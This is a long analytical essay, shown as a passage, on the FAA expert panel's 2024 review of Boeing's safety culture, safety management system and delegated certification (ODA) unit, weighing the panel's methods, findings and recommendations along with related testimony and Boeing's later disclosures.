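An interviewer can follow up on an answer, which a survey cannot do. De Luis gave an example at a Senate hearing in April 2024, the record of which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025). He and Dillinger had asked employees who check finished aircraft what they found most often, and the employees said stray debris. When de Luis asked whether anyone traced the debris to its source, they said that they filed a report and somebody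 was supposed to look into it, but the debris kept turning up. A survey that asked only whether staff report debris would have shown that they did, but not that the problem continued.

The panel wrote its criteria for evaluating the answers after the interviews. Researchers often do this in exploratory work because they don't know in advance what people will raise. But the criteria may then match impressions the interviewers have already formed. Researchers usually guard against this by having two people classify the same answers independently and comparing the results. The panel didn't describe any such check, and it didn't publish its questions or criteria.

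FAA data analysts helped with the interviews and surveys, providing skills and labor that the confidentiality agreements kept the panel from getting elsewhere. But the analysts worked for an agency whose managers and staff were among the people interviewed.

### Boeing's conduct

Boeing answered requests for documents, arranged the logistics of the interviews and sent specialists to the panel's workshops. The panel thanked the company in its report, and Cantwell told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had cooperated with the interviews. There is no public sign that Boeing refused anyone entry or blocked an interview.

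When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well the changes to the ODA unit were working, the company supplied none. The panel concluded that Boeing was not tracking the results. That is the most natural reading, but Boeing might also have had data that it did not find or did not want to share. It was hard for the panel to tell which, because it relied on requests and its members could ask only for records they had reason to think existed.

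Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The panel did not report what the lawyers said, how many people they briefed, or who chose the interviewees. Arranging the logistics could have meant only booking rooms, or it could have included deciding whom to interview.

Briefings and company involvement could have biased the evidence for or against Boeing. They probably made it too favorable on retaliation, because employees who were nervous or had been picked by management would be less likely to complain. The complaints the panel did hear are more credible for that reason. But caution could also have made employees seem to know less than they did. The panel reported that many employees did not demonstrate knowledge of Boeing's safety programs, and an employee who had just heard from a lawyer may have kept her answers short.

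The panel itself put more emphasis on Boeing's lack of curiosity. Members had hoped to exchange ideas and tried to model the review on "Seek, Speak & Listen," a set of habits Boeing promotes among its staff. They observed that the company spoke a great deal but did little seeking or listening. Interviewees asked them few questions, and some members thought employees saw the review as an audit. Meshkati told the senators that members had volunteered to help Boeing solve some of its problems but that, in his case at least, nobody had asked for help.

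This is weak evidence about safety culture. The review was much closer to an audit than to a collaboration, since it could lead the FAA to take away Boeing's delegated powers. A company with an excellent safety record might also have told its employees to answer the questions and volunteer nothing more.

### How far the evidence goes

De Luis told the Senate Commerce Committee that the panel was "not empowered to conduct a statistically significant, all-encompassing review" and that he was recounting anecdotes about retaliation. In its report, the panel acknowledged that its assessment of safety culture was mainly qualitative, and it recommended that Boeing pay for regular, thorough assessments, including some by outside specialists.

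The most serious gap is the lack of numbers. The findings refer to "many" employees, "some" unit members or "a majority" of those interviewed. De Luis described the total of 250 as the number of Boeing employees interviewed, but the panel's report includes FAA staff in that figure and does not give the split. Boeing's ODA unit alone had more than 1,000 people, and nobody outside the panel knows how many of them it interviewed. At the hearing, Dillinger said that 95 percent of respondents to one survey did not know who Boeing's chief of safety was, but she did not say how many people had responded or which part of the company they worked in.

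The review gives no counts, so it can't show whether pressure on unit members had eased since the crashes. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 percent of those surveyed perceived undue pressure. The panel could have asked a sample of unit members the same question and compared the results from before and after the crashes. It also had no comparison with other companies, apart from the experience of its own members. Meshkati testified that the manufacturers represented on the panel "do ODA correctly," but the panel did not study them.

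The panel also wrote that the onus was on Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety, so a lack of evidence counted against the company. This rule is reasonable for a company that certifies aircraft on the government's behalf, because the public should not have to prove that such a company is unfit. In five of its 27 findings, the panel reported that it could not find or determine something. These findings show that Boeing failed to demonstrate good practice, but they do not prove that its practice was bad.

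The evidence is better suited to showing that a weakness exists than to measuring it, and much of what the panel reported was simply that a weakness existed. A single procedure can show that a manager could end up investigating a complaint from his own department. A handful of unit members who describe unwanted changes in their assignments can show that Boeing's reforms had not removed the fear of retaliation, even if most of their colleagues felt safe.

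The panel's sources also supported one another. De Luis testified that both interviews and surveys showed a gap between what managers said about safety and what employees experienced, at almost every level and site the panel visited. Those two sources overlap, since the same unhappy employee could have appeared in each. The documents and the FAA interviews were more independent. The manuals were complicated and frequently revised, which makes it more believable that employees were confused, and FAA staff separately doubted that Boeing's safety management system would last.

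Public events may also have influenced the panel. It had no mandate to investigate accidents, but it wrote that quality problems at Boeing during the review had "amplified" its concerns. In one case, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, seven weeks before the report appeared.

No member published a dissent. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, called this "no small accomplishment," and de Luis credited the two co-chairs with bringing an "at-times unruly group" to agreement. The absence of dissent is weaker evidence of agreement than a recorded vote, because members could have softened the wording or let a finding pass without supporting it. Still, the members included the manager of the FAA's Boeing office and people from airlines waiting for Boeing aircraft and companies that sold it engines. They all had a reason to object to a critical report and a legal right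 to attach their objections.

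## What the panel found about safety culture and safety management

Boeing's written safety procedures followed the international framework, but many of the employees who were supposed to use them did not know what they were for. This problem recurs throughout the panel's first 14 findings, seven on safety culture and seven on the safety management system. These findings led to 29 of the 53 recommendations. Boeing alone was responsible for 28 of the 29 and shared the other with the FAA.

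Congress had asked how well Boeing instilled a commitment to safety above all other priorities, and the panel asked the company for proof. The panel wrote in its report, published by the FAA, that the documents, survey answers and interviews provided no "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's descriptions. It did not give the company an overall grade. Panel member Tracy Dillinger later wrote in an answer to the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing's safety culture was strong and effective in some places and improving in others, while some areas needed much more attention.

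### What executives said and what employees knew

The panel described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Boeing called its changes since the two crashes a "safety journey", but many of the employees the panel interviewed did not know what the new programs were for or how they worked.

Boeing had put most of its effort into two of the five components of a safety culture, just culture and reporting culture. Most of the employees interviewed still lacked what the panel called "skillful awareness" of those two, though some could give examples from their daily work. Employees were less able to give examples of the other three (flexible, learning and informed culture), which Boeing's safety policy only implied.

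Boeing had also changed the meaning of informed culture. James Reason's version depends on what executives know about hazards, but Boeing described it mainly as each employee's duty to complete training and each manager's duty to make it available. An executive could meet that definition without learning anything about conditions in the factory.

A mechanic can work safely without knowing the term "just culture", so not knowing safety terms is poor evidence of danger. The panel partly accepted this, since it advised Boeing to explain its programs in words each group of workers already used. Javier de Luis told the Senate Commerce Committee about a better test, in which interviewers asked employees what safety measure they were working toward and how they knew they were doing something safely. The employees could talk about production targets but couldn't answer the questions about safety.

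De Luis thought employees were judging managers by what they did. He testified that employees heard that safety came first but saw that this was true only as long as the company met its production milestones. Boeing's finance chief, Brian West, had also recently told investors that for years the company "prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right." West's statement strongly supports the panel's conclusion because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

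According to de Luis, only a threat to a worker's life or health could stop the production line. A mechanic who found any other defect wrote it up and the aircraft moved on, so workers at a later station sometimes had to take finished work apart to make the repair. If he was right, Boeing had little of the flexible culture it had adopted, in which the person who understands a problem can hold an aircraft back. The panel made no finding on this, so the claim rests on his testimony.

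Boeing's own account was more encouraging. In the proxy statement it sent to shareholders before its 2023 annual meeting, it reported that 93 percent of employees felt comfortable discussing concerns with their manager. This is compatible with the panel's finding that employees preferred to take concerns to their managers. The panel mainly criticized what happened, or failed to happen, after employees raised those concerns.

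Employees' understanding also varied from site to site. The panel told Boeing to measure awareness at each location and reduce the differences between plants such as Renton and Everett in Washington and Charleston in South Carolina. It wanted senior leaders to run regular surveys and report on each resulting correction until it was complete.

### How a concern could get lost

Suppose an electrician at a Boeing plant outside Washington state finds that a sharp-edged bracket has nicked a bundle of wires. It is the second such bracket she has seen that week.

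She first has to recognize the problem with the bracket as a safety matter. Boeing's manuals set out the duties of people with safety jobs, but most employees and contractors had to infer their role in safety from documents about general conduct. She might reasonably treat the bracket as a nuisance, file down the edge and carry on.

Boeing had several reporting systems, and employees did not understand which one to use or when. The panel worried that this confusion would discourage some people from reporting at all. Dillinger told the senators that having several systems can be useful, because an employee who gets nowhere with one can try another. But employees can do that only if they know which one to try next.

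Boeing preferred that employees report concerns about product safety, workplace safety, quality and ethics through Speak Up, an online portal it opened in 2019. Employees still regarded the portal as new when the panel interviewed them in 2023, and they did not trust it to keep them anonymous. That fear is reasonable even if nobody leaks a name, because the details of a report can identify the person who filed it. If only two electricians work on a part of the aircraft during a shift, for example, anyone who knows the schedule may be able to tell which one filed the report.

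An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which is common at airlines, might protect her better. The company, the employees' union and the FAA jointly handle confidential reports, and a person who reports a mistake does not face punishment for it. Because the FAA also sees the report, a single manager cannot suppress it. De Luis gave the example of a mechanic who cannot remember whether he put the locking pins in a panel. He reports his doubt, and the airline first makes sure the aircraft is safe, then looks for a fault in the procedure or the training.

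Boeing had an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) with the machinists' union in Washington state, but it did not cover all of Boeing's sites or employee groups. American Airlines had praised its own ASAP to the panel. Some members pointed out that a company with a properly working safety management system (SMS) would not need an ASAP. De Luis agreed in principle but did not think Boeing had a properly working SMS.

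The electrician in this example tells her manager, as most Boeing employees preferred to do. He has the wires replaced and the bracket smoothed within the hour. But the panel could not verify that managers recorded such reports systematically, and found that the reports did not consistently reach the SMS. Another electrician may be finding the same damage on a different production line, and nobody would connect the two cases. Nobody outside the team would check whether the repair was sound, either.

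This was probably the most serious gap in the reporting system because it affected the route employees used most. It also meant that an executive looking at the SMS data would see fewer hazards than employees had pointed out.

The panel learned that managers who decided pay, promotion and discipline might also investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the organization. If the electrician files a formal report, the manager who told her to keep installing the brackets could judge it and also decide her next raise. The panel did not say how often this happened, but the possibility made some employees hesitate to report concerns. The panel found a similar fear of retaliation among the unit members who do the FAA's work.

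She may also never learn what happened to her report, since Boeing did not consistently tell people the outcome. If she hears nothing, she can't tell whether her report led to a new bracket design or nobody read it. After this happens a few times, she may stop reporting.

The panel had a recommendation for each of these weak points:

| How the concern could get lost | What the panel recommended |
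|---|---|
| The employee does not recognize it as a safety matter | Explain the SMS and all five components of safety culture in terms each group of workers uses |
| She does not know which reporting system to use | Make sure employees, contractors and suppliers understand each system and when to use it |
| She fears that others will identify her | Strengthen and better explain the anonymity of Speak Up, and set up an ASAP at every site |
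| Her manager deals with it informally | Require managers to document and track informal safety reports, resolve them and assess their risk under the SMS |
| A manager in her own chain investigates | Create an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust |
| She hears nothing more | Give her timely feedback, and tell the whole company what changed as a result of reports |

Some employees would say less if managers had to record every informal report. Employees may prefer reporting to their managers because a conversation is quick and creates no file. De Luis accepted that an immediate repair might be enough for minor problems. The panel applied its recommendation to "safety-related" reports, which left Boeing to decide which problems counted as minor.

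The number of reports is a poor guide to whether Speak Up, Boeing's reporting system, is working. Boeing told shareholders that Speak Up received twice as many reports in 2022 as in 2021. De Luis had read that reports rose by 500 percent after the door plug blew out in January 2024. An increase could mean that employees trust the system more, that they are finding more defects, or that managers have just reminded everyone to use it. De Luis said he had asked Boeing how many reports it would normally expect and never got a clear answer.

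Boeing later worked on two of the faults. According to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the company had invested in Speak Up to strengthen confidentiality and keep employees informed about the status and resolution of their reports.

### A safety management system written for regulators

An SMS has four parts: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. Boeing had concentrated on risk management and had done some work on policy, but the panel judged that it had not fully implemented the framework. In the example of the sharp bracket, Boeing would have had a procedure for judging the danger but a weaker one for checking whether a new design had removed it.

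The panel's recommendation on this finding was only to "mature all pillars of SMS". The panel did not say how to measure maturity, so Boeing and the FAA would have to agree on a measure before anyone could say the work was finished.

Members read dozens of SMS documents and presentations and concluded that Boeing had written them to comply with international and FAA requirements. De Luis compared this to teaching a teenager to drive from the traffic statutes instead of the driver's manual. Boeing's reason was practical, since it wanted the FAA to accept the system. But the documents were much less useful to a mechanic, and frequent revisions added to the confusion.

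The panel told Boeing to adapt the documents so that employees at every level could follow them, and to draw on its unions' knowledge to do it. The two unions that represented Boeing workers on the panel stood to gain influence from this proposal, but it was still sensible because their members have to use the instructions.

Boeing's training had a similar weakness. Every employee had to take SMS training in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Its organizers told the panel that the first year's course was academic, the second was more personal and the third used realistic scenarios. The panel praised this progress, but the figures Boeing supplied showed how many people had completed the courses, not what they could do afterward. Boeing told shareholders that it had provided SMS training to more than 130,000 employees in 2022, "helping them understand their roles". The following year, many of the people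 the panel interviewed still did not understand the system.

Boeing also tracked its safety goals on an electronic dashboard. Few employees, and not all managers, knew that the various measures existed or how they differed. The panel could not tell which measures belonged to the SMS and which came from older tracking methods. It asked Boeing to tailor the measures to each worksite and check that they were valid.

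This confusion arose partly because Boeing chose to keep its older safety processes, often known inside the company as Safety Review Board activities, and run the SMS alongside them. In 2009 Boeing had told the FAA that its "first and foremost concern" was that new rules should not disrupt effective existing systems. In 2023 employees told the panel that the SMS was not supposed to disrupt those systems.

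There is a reasonable case for this caution, since a company that replaces a working safety process with an untested one may lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. But the SMS could not be the overarching program the manuals described while much of the safety work went on outside it. A hazard recorded in one system might not appear in the other, and employees could conclude that the older system was the one that mattered. The panel asked Boeing to work out where the older processes overlapped or conflicted with the SMS and to plan how to resolve this, but it did not tell Boeing to abolish them.

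Employees in all kinds of jobs doubted that the SMS would last. De Luis said interviewers often heard people predict that Boeing would go back to its old ways once attention moved on. Such doubts can help cause the program to fail, since people put little effort into something they expect to disappear. The panel recommended measurable long-term goals and regular progress reports to staff.

Finding 14 concerns business decisions, which cause many safety problems. Boeing had detailed procedures for using the SMS to evaluate product safety decisions, and it showed the panel that it also evaluated some business decisions this way. But it had no detailed procedure for determining which business decisions affect safety or how to evaluate them.

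Suppose Boeing switched to a cheaper supplier for the electrician's bracket. The company could use the SMS to examine the sharp edge once somebody reported it, but nobody would have examined the change of supplier beforehand unless a manager happened to see it as a safety question. The same applies to a higher production rate, like the increases Ed Pierson objected to in 2018, or to a round of layoffs. The panel blamed reorganization, downsizing and the relocation of Boeing's headquarters for the decline of the company's expertise in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

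The panel asked for detailed procedures specifying which business activities to evaluate and how. This may be the most far-reaching of the 29 recommendations because it would bring safety specialists into decisions that executives normally make on cost and schedule. It would also be hard to apply, because almost every business decision at an aircraft manufacturer affects safety somewhat, and a company that evaluated all of them would soon treat the evaluations as a formality.

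One of the 14 findings was entirely positive. Boeing's SMS Champions Program taught the principles of the system to groups of employees, who then explained them to colleagues in their work areas. This avoided the problem with the manuals because a colleague can explain a procedure in terms of the job at hand. During interviews, panel members urged executives to adopt the program, and the panel recommended expanding it to every site.

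### Product safety in executive pay

The panel also examined how Boeing paid its executives. A bonus formula is useful evidence of a company's priorities because the board has to quantify them.

In 2022 Boeing's board based 75 percent of the company's performance score on financial results and 25 percent on five operational goals, each worth five percentage points. The goals were product safety, employee safety, quality, climate, and equity, diversity and inclusion. Boeing missed the employee safety and quality goals but met the other three, so it earned 15 points for operations. In the commercial airplane business, financial results brought the total to 116 percent of the target.

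Product safety therefore accounted for 5 of 116 points, or about 4 percent of the annual incentive award. The panel reached the same figure by treating product safety as one third of a component weighted at 15 percent. Boeing's proxy statement shows that 15 was the component's result and 25 was its weight, but this does not change the figure.

Stan Deal, the head of the commercial airplane business, had an annual bonus target of $1.5 million and received $1.74 million, although the company missed its goal that year for reducing rework, the repair of faulty production. The product safety goal contributed $75,000 of his bonus. His salary, annual target and long-term target came to $8.2 million, so missing the safety goal would have cost him less than 1 percent of his target pay.

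For this goal, Boeing tracked its progress in developing engineering standards and setting up technical boards and councils as it built up its SMS. The goal did not directly measure whether aircraft were safer, so an executive could earn the full five points in a year when defects increased if the new standards and boards were on schedule.

The 4 percent figure leaves out some incentives. The board considered safety when it scored each executive's individual performance, and that score multiplied the whole award. From 2020, the board could also take back incentive pay from executives whose misconduct or negligence compromised safety. Executives also had to complete SMS training to receive their long-term awards, although this again rewarded attendance.

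Boeing could also argue that financial results depend on safety. Its 2026 proxy statement lists safety and getting the work right the first time among the things that drive cash flow, earnings and revenue. The cost of the MAX crashes showed that this is true over a decade, but it is less reliable over a single year. Delivering an aircraft brings in cash at once, while a hidden defect may cost nothing until after the bonus is paid.

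Boeing dropped product safety as a separate goal for 2023. It said other measures would cover product safety, including a new goal for production stability. It also added tailored safety measures to its top executives' evaluations. For 2024, the company based the operational part of the bonus on safety and quality, according to an opinion column in the NZ Herald.

For 2025, Boeing gave financial results a weight of 80 percent and a scorecard covering safety and business execution a weight of 20 percent. It planned to keep this structure in 2026. The safety goals were more closely tied to factory conditions than the 2022 goals, and included hours of rework per airplane and the amount of unfinished work when an aircraft left the factory. But the board did not set fixed weights for the individual goals, so shareholders can no longer repeat the panel's calculation.

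### From "top priority" to "foundation"

In April 2022, Boeing's safety policy included the words "we make safety our top priority". The company changed this to "safety is our foundation" in August 2023, during the panel's review, and kept the new wording when executives re-signed the policy in January 2024.

In the Act that created the panel, Congress also told the FAA to require manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics stating that safety is the organization's highest priority. The FAA proposed such a rule in January 2023, and seven months later Boeing removed similar words from its policy. The removal broke no rule, because the FAA's rule was only a proposal, and Boeing could still have put the statement in a separate code.

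The new wording is reasonable because a company can rearrange its priorities when a deadline approaches, but a foundation is supposed to stay in place whatever the company builds. Similarly, Dillinger quoted a former NASA safety chief who used to say that safety was not the mission but the way to carry it out.

However, the old wording was more useful in an argument when safety and the schedule conflicted, which Congress had asked the panel about. An engineer who wanted to delay a delivery could point to a policy that ranked safety first. Her manager can't tell what to do in that conflict from a policy that calls safety the foundation.

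The panel recorded the change but did not recommend that Boeing reverse it, and acknowledged that a regulator might find such a phrase hard to enforce. It also made no recommendations about executive pay. In its 2026 proxy statement, Boeing still called safety "the foundation of everything we do".

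## What the panel found about delegated certification and the FAA

Boeing's reorganization of its ODA unit made it harder for managers to pressure the employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, but managers could still affect those employees' pay and careers. The panel covered this in findings 15 to 27, which deal mainly with the law's third question, whether Boeing could make sound decisions about delegated work. These 13 findings led to 24 recommendations, including all seven that the panel addressed to the FAA alone.

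### How Boeing reorganized the unit

The unit had more than 1,000 members, according to the panel's report, which the FAA published. Some inspected parts and aircraft, some approved designs or witnessed tests, and others handled administration.

Boeing organizes its employees both into functional groups by discipline, such as structural engineering, and into program groups by airplane. Panel member Najmedin Meshkati told the Senate Commerce Committee that unit members used to report through the program groups and now reported through the functional groups.

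Suppose a unit member working on the 777 must decide whether a test report on a redesigned hydraulic pump meets the rules. Under the old structure, her supervisor belongs to the 777 program. If she rejects the report, the program has to repeat the test and may miss a delivery date. Her supervisor is responsible for meeting that date and also decides her raise.

Under the new structure, she reports to an engineering manager who is not responsible for the 777's schedule. The ODA's administrators work in the chief aerospace safety office, separately from the design engineers. If the 777's managers pressure her, she can use the Speak Up portal or go to the ombudsperson, who reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022). She can also call the FAA, and under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, Boeing may not forbid her to do so.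 Under a policy the FAA adopted in September 2022, Boeing must investigate every allegation of interference and send the agency the results, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*.

The panel concluded that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere and retaliate, and that Boeing communicated the unit members' independence effectively. But the change was incomplete. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures that the panel read still described the old structure. The engineer in the example might have a new manager on the organization chart while the 777 program still directed her work.

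The panel told Boeing to finish the change, update its procedures and give the FAA a timeline for doing so. It also asked the company to find a way to evaluate whether the new structure worked.

### Pay, furloughs and annual audits

After the reorganization, the engineer would still be a Boeing employee, and the company's managers would set her salary, decide on her promotions and rank her against her colleagues for furloughs. The panel named salary and furlough ranking as the main remaining opportunities for retaliation, and wrote that these opportunities affected how well unit members could do their delegated work. Some unit members reported that their leaders had begun to treat them differently or had made unrequested changes to their assignments.

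The new manager may also know little about the engineer's daily work and ask the 777's managers how she has performed. Those managers could then influence her evaluation even though they don't supervise her.

The Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), the union for Boeing's engineers, alleged that something similar had happened to two unit members. According to SPEEA (2024), the two had insisted that Boeing reevaluate earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787 to account for a new FAA advisory. The dispute began in 2022, and Boeing redid the analysis after almost six months of debate, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Both engineers received "identical" negative evaluations, which help determine raises, promotions and layoffs, according to Fortune (2024).

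The union said the engineers' manager admitted giving both low ratings because managers on the 777 and 787, whose work Boeing had to redo, had asked for it. According to the union's account in Jotup's *SPEEA Alleges Retaliation in Boeing ODA Case*, one engineer left the company and the other filed a complaint through Speak Up.

Boeing said its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. An FAA spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the agency was investigating. The union made its allegations public two months after the panel reported, and Richard Plunkett, who spoke for the union about the evaluations, had served on the panel. The case is therefore not fully independent support for the panel's finding. But if the union is right, moving unit members to different supervisors does not stop program managers from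 punishing them.

The legal definition of interference makes such cases hard to prove. It covers conflicting duties and "blatant or egregious statements or behavior" that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence a unit member's work. A disappointing raise several months after a dispute is not blatant, and the manager can usually give another reason for it. The panel suggested that Boeing look for improvements even when an investigation does not substantiate a complaint. It also asked for clear policies and a transparent way to resolve retaliation claims for both union and non-union employees.

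Annual audits gave company managers another source of power over unit members. The FAA requires Boeing to audit its own unit every year, and Boeing let people from outside the unit help assess each engineer's delegated work. These included the engineer's company supervisor, who also had authority over the engineer's pay and career path. A supervisor who disliked the decision on the hydraulic pump could therefore help judge whether the engineer was doing the FAA's work properly. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider whether excluding people outside the unit from these assessments would better protect its members.

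The panel did not recommend that Boeing take decisions about pay or furloughs away from company managers, even though it had identified these decisions as a remaining problem. At the Senate hearing, Javier de Luis went further and said the FAA should examine how the unit fits into the company and require independence in decisions that affect its members' livelihoods.

He and Meshkati also raised the issue of contractors serving as unit members. Boeing could end a contractor's work much more easily than an employee's, so a contractor took a greater risk by rejecting a report. De Luis accepted that Boeing might need to bring back a recently retired specialist, but he thought this should be the exception. The panel's recommendations did not address the issue.

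The rules against interference also made some engineers and unit members hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and some regarded a heated discussion as interference. This could make the work worse, because a junior engineer preparing a test can learn a lot by asking a unit member what evidence the FAA will expect. The panel told Boeing to make clear that unit members could mentor colleagues and help them show compliance without undue influence. This is sensible, although a unit member who gives detailed advice on a report may later have to judge the results.

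### Whether the reforms worked

Boeing gave the panel no measurements of its reforms' effects, so the panel wrote that it could not determine how far the reforms had instilled a commitment to safety above all other priorities. The panel recommended that Boeing assess this as part of its work with the FAA.

Boeing did have some relevant data. In May 2022 it commissioned an outside company to survey the unit's more than 1,000 members, of whom 71 percent responded. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2023* (2023) includes the main results, which can be compared with those of the company's 2016 survey:

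| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived undue pressure (2016) or interference (2022) | 39% | 13.9% |
| Worried about the consequences of reporting it (2016) or about retaliation for reporting concerns (2022) | 29% | 24.1% |

In 2022, 49.4 percent also said they were seeing improvement. The comparison is rough because the wording of the questions may have changed, and members who feared retaliation may have been less willing to respond. Still, the figures fit the panel's conclusions well. The share who perceived pressure fell by almost two thirds, while the share who feared the consequences of reporting fell only slightly. A reorganization that separated unit members from program managers but left the company in control of their pay could produce that pattern.

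The panel cited the same Boeing report when it described the company's "Seek, Speak & Listen" habits, but it did not mention these results. They weaken the panel's conclusion that Boeing was not actively monitoring whether its reforms worked, but they do not refute it, because one survey cannot show which reform made the difference and the ombudsperson program was new that year.

Boeing surveyed more than 900 employees in 2025, and 62 percent responded. The company reported that employees' perceptions of interference had improved by a statistically significant amount since 2022, and that awareness of the channels for reporting it was very high.

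### The loss of experienced staff

Boeing had enough unit members when the panel studied it, but as a group they were becoming less experienced. Many senior people had left or retired during the pandemic. The FAA complained in 2021 that Boeing was replacing them with people who lacked expertise, as Gates reported in *FAA says Boeing is appointing people lacking expertise to oversee airplane certification*. That October the agency ordered its staff to review every new unit member chosen by companies with delegated authority over designs.

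More engineers left in 2023. De Luis told senators in a written answer that many could not afford to stay because they would have lost a large part of their retirement savings. He thought Boeing could have avoided this with better planning and pay. Boeing had introduced incentive pay for unit members, but people told the panel that the company's efforts to keep them were neither timely nor effective.

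When senior members leave, those who remain have to do more of the delegated work and have less time to train junior engineers. The panel warned that certification plans and test reports might then be of lower quality when they first reached the unit. Senior members would have to spend more time correcting them, leaving even less time for training.

Experience also helps engineers stay independent. An engineer who has certified many hydraulic systems can explain why a test is inadequate and is harder to replace. Someone new to the role may be less sure of her judgment and more likely to yield to pressure.

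Unit members outside Boeing's main sites at Renton and Everett felt less supported by the unit's managers. Some engineers outside the Washington state area felt isolated when making decisions and had little organized mentoring. A unit member at another plant might have to reject a report with no experienced colleague nearby to check her reasoning or support her. The panel asked Boeing to provide the same support at every site and to improve communication between sites and disciplines.

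The panel also told Boeing to do more to recruit and keep unit members, noting that the company would need them to maintain or increase production. The FAA had a similar problem with the staff who supervised Boeing, and the panel told the agency to create or improve programs to retain them. In December 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* listed recruiting, retaining and training inspectors among the agency's continuing difficulties.

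### FAA managers who overruled their own team

FAA employees told the panel about cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the agency's oversight team and a unit member. The managers had consulted neither.

This could undo the protections inside Boeing. Suppose the engineer rejects the report on the hydraulic pump despite the risk to her career, and the FAA's oversight team agrees with her. Boeing then appeals to an FAA manager, who accepts the report. The engineer has angered the program's managers for nothing, and the next unit member has less reason to object.

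The House investigators had described similar cases before the panel existed. Senator Maria Cantwell told the panel's witnesses that FAA management had also overruled an engineer about the 787's lithium-ion battery. The FAA later grounded the aircraft after battery fires.

But the panel did not say how many instances it heard about, when they happened or what the disputes concerned. So readers cannot tell whether the practice continued after Congress changed the law in 2020, or whether the managers were wrong on the technical questions. A manager may have good reason to overrule a specialist, for example if two offices interpret a rule differently.

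The panel proposed a modest remedy, telling the FAA to require managers to consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed regulatory question and to make sure staff at every level understood the requirement. A manager could still side with Boeing after hearing the team's objections. The panel did not ask for a written explanation of each decision, which would have helped Congress or an inspector general review the decisions later.

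### FAA staff who asked unit members for too much

The panel also found that some FAA staff had asked unit members for information outside the members' delegated work. The subjects included Boeing's control of its suppliers, its oversight of quality, safety problems on aircraft in service, and decisions about parts that did not conform to the design. Staff and unit members had a good, familiar working relationship, which made such requests easy.

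The panel told the FAA not to pressure or require unit members to provide information about matters outside their responsibilities. For example, an FAA engineer discussing a hydraulic pump might ask a unit member whether its supplier has had other problems. Answering could make her an informant on other parts of the company, and her colleagues might then stop confiding in her. The panel thought Boeing, as the ODA holder, or the FAA itself should handle such matters.

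This recommendation might lead a cautious FAA engineer to avoid a question that would have uncovered a problem like the one before the MAX crashes, when unit members knew important facts that did not reach the FAA. However, the panel did not ask unit members to stay silent, and federal law protects their right to speak to the agency. FAA staff can also ask Boeing directly about suppliers.

### Doubts about the FAA's oversight of safety management

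The panel doubted that the FAA could oversee Boeing's SMS effectively once the agency required manufacturers to have one. Judging an SMS is harder than checking a part against a drawing, because the inspector has to decide whether the company finds its own hazards, ranks them sensibly and checks that its corrections work. Much of the panel's earlier criticism concerned Boeing's SMS, which the FAA had accepted in 2020.

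The panel told the FAA to foster an effective safety culture and publish a plan for preparing its engineers and inspectors for this work. It also told the agency to define measures of success jointly with industry. Manufacturers know which data they can collect, but they have a reason to prefer measures they can easily meet. The panel did not suggest giving unions or outside specialists a role in choosing the measures.

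De Luis pointed out that the FAA had a safety management system for air traffic control but not for the rest of its work. He found it hard to see how the agency could supervise Boeing's system without running one of its own. Meshkati suggested that Congress create a panel modeled on the Boeing review to examine how well the government was carrying out its own safety program.

### Pilots and human factors

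The panel used the clause about other safety matters to examine two groups whose advice Boeing needed when designing aircraft. Pilots had no consistent way to reach the company's highest decision-makers, and some interviewees thought pilots' influence depended on who the executives were. The panel wanted the top pilot to have enough authority to be heard on flight safety, training and human factors. It also recommended a written process for recording and resolving every flight safety concern that flight or test crew members raised, with the records available to the FAA on request.

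Boeing was once a leader in human factors, and its specialists helped design the flight decks of the 757 and 767. The company was rebuilding this expertise after years of decline, and the panel asked it to move faster and work with outside experts. The panel also wanted human factors to become a "design practice", Boeing's term for an engineering standard with a board of specialists who enforce it and approve any exceptions. Meshkati personally wanted the head of human factors to have as much power as the chief engineer.

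These recommendations relate to the faults behind the MAX crashes, because Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS faster than one of its test pilots did. Cantwell told the hearing that Congress had already barred the FAA from delegating human factors assessments. This left more of the final judgment to the FAA, but Boeing still needed the expertise to design a flight deck well.

### Boeing's fitness to hold delegated powers

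The panel gave no overall verdict on whether Boeing was fit to certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. It found that Boeing provided its certification unit with sufficient facilities, resources and support staff, and that the unit was able to follow its approved procedures. But it also found that experience was declining, that retaliation was still possible, and that Boeing had not yet integrated its safety management system (SMS) with the unit's work.

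The panel did not recommend that the FAA limit, suspend or withdraw Boeing's ODA, although the law restated the agency's power to do so. In several recommendations, including the one about recruiting more unit members, the panel assumed that Boeing would keep at least some of its delegated powers. Apart from recommendations 51 to 53, which concerned an action plan and checks on its progress, the panel attached no conditions to Boeing's continued use of the ODA.

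The law did not clearly require the panel to decide whether Boeing was fit, since it left that judgment to the FAA. The panel did not find Boeing unfit, which suggests that either nobody proposed such a finding or fewer than the required ten members supported it.

None of the three members who testified asked the FAA to end delegation. Meshkati said there was nothing inherently wrong with the ODA system, and de Luis thought some form of delegation would always be necessary because the leading experts on new technology work for the companies. But de Luis also said Boeing needed to prove it could handle delegated work, and that restoring trust would take many years. Dillinger said Boeing's safety culture still posed a risk to the process.

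The panel did not specify what would count as proof. For example, it did not say what share of unit members would have to report interference before the FAA should take back some of Boeing's powers.

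## How the FAA, Boeing and Congress responded in 2024

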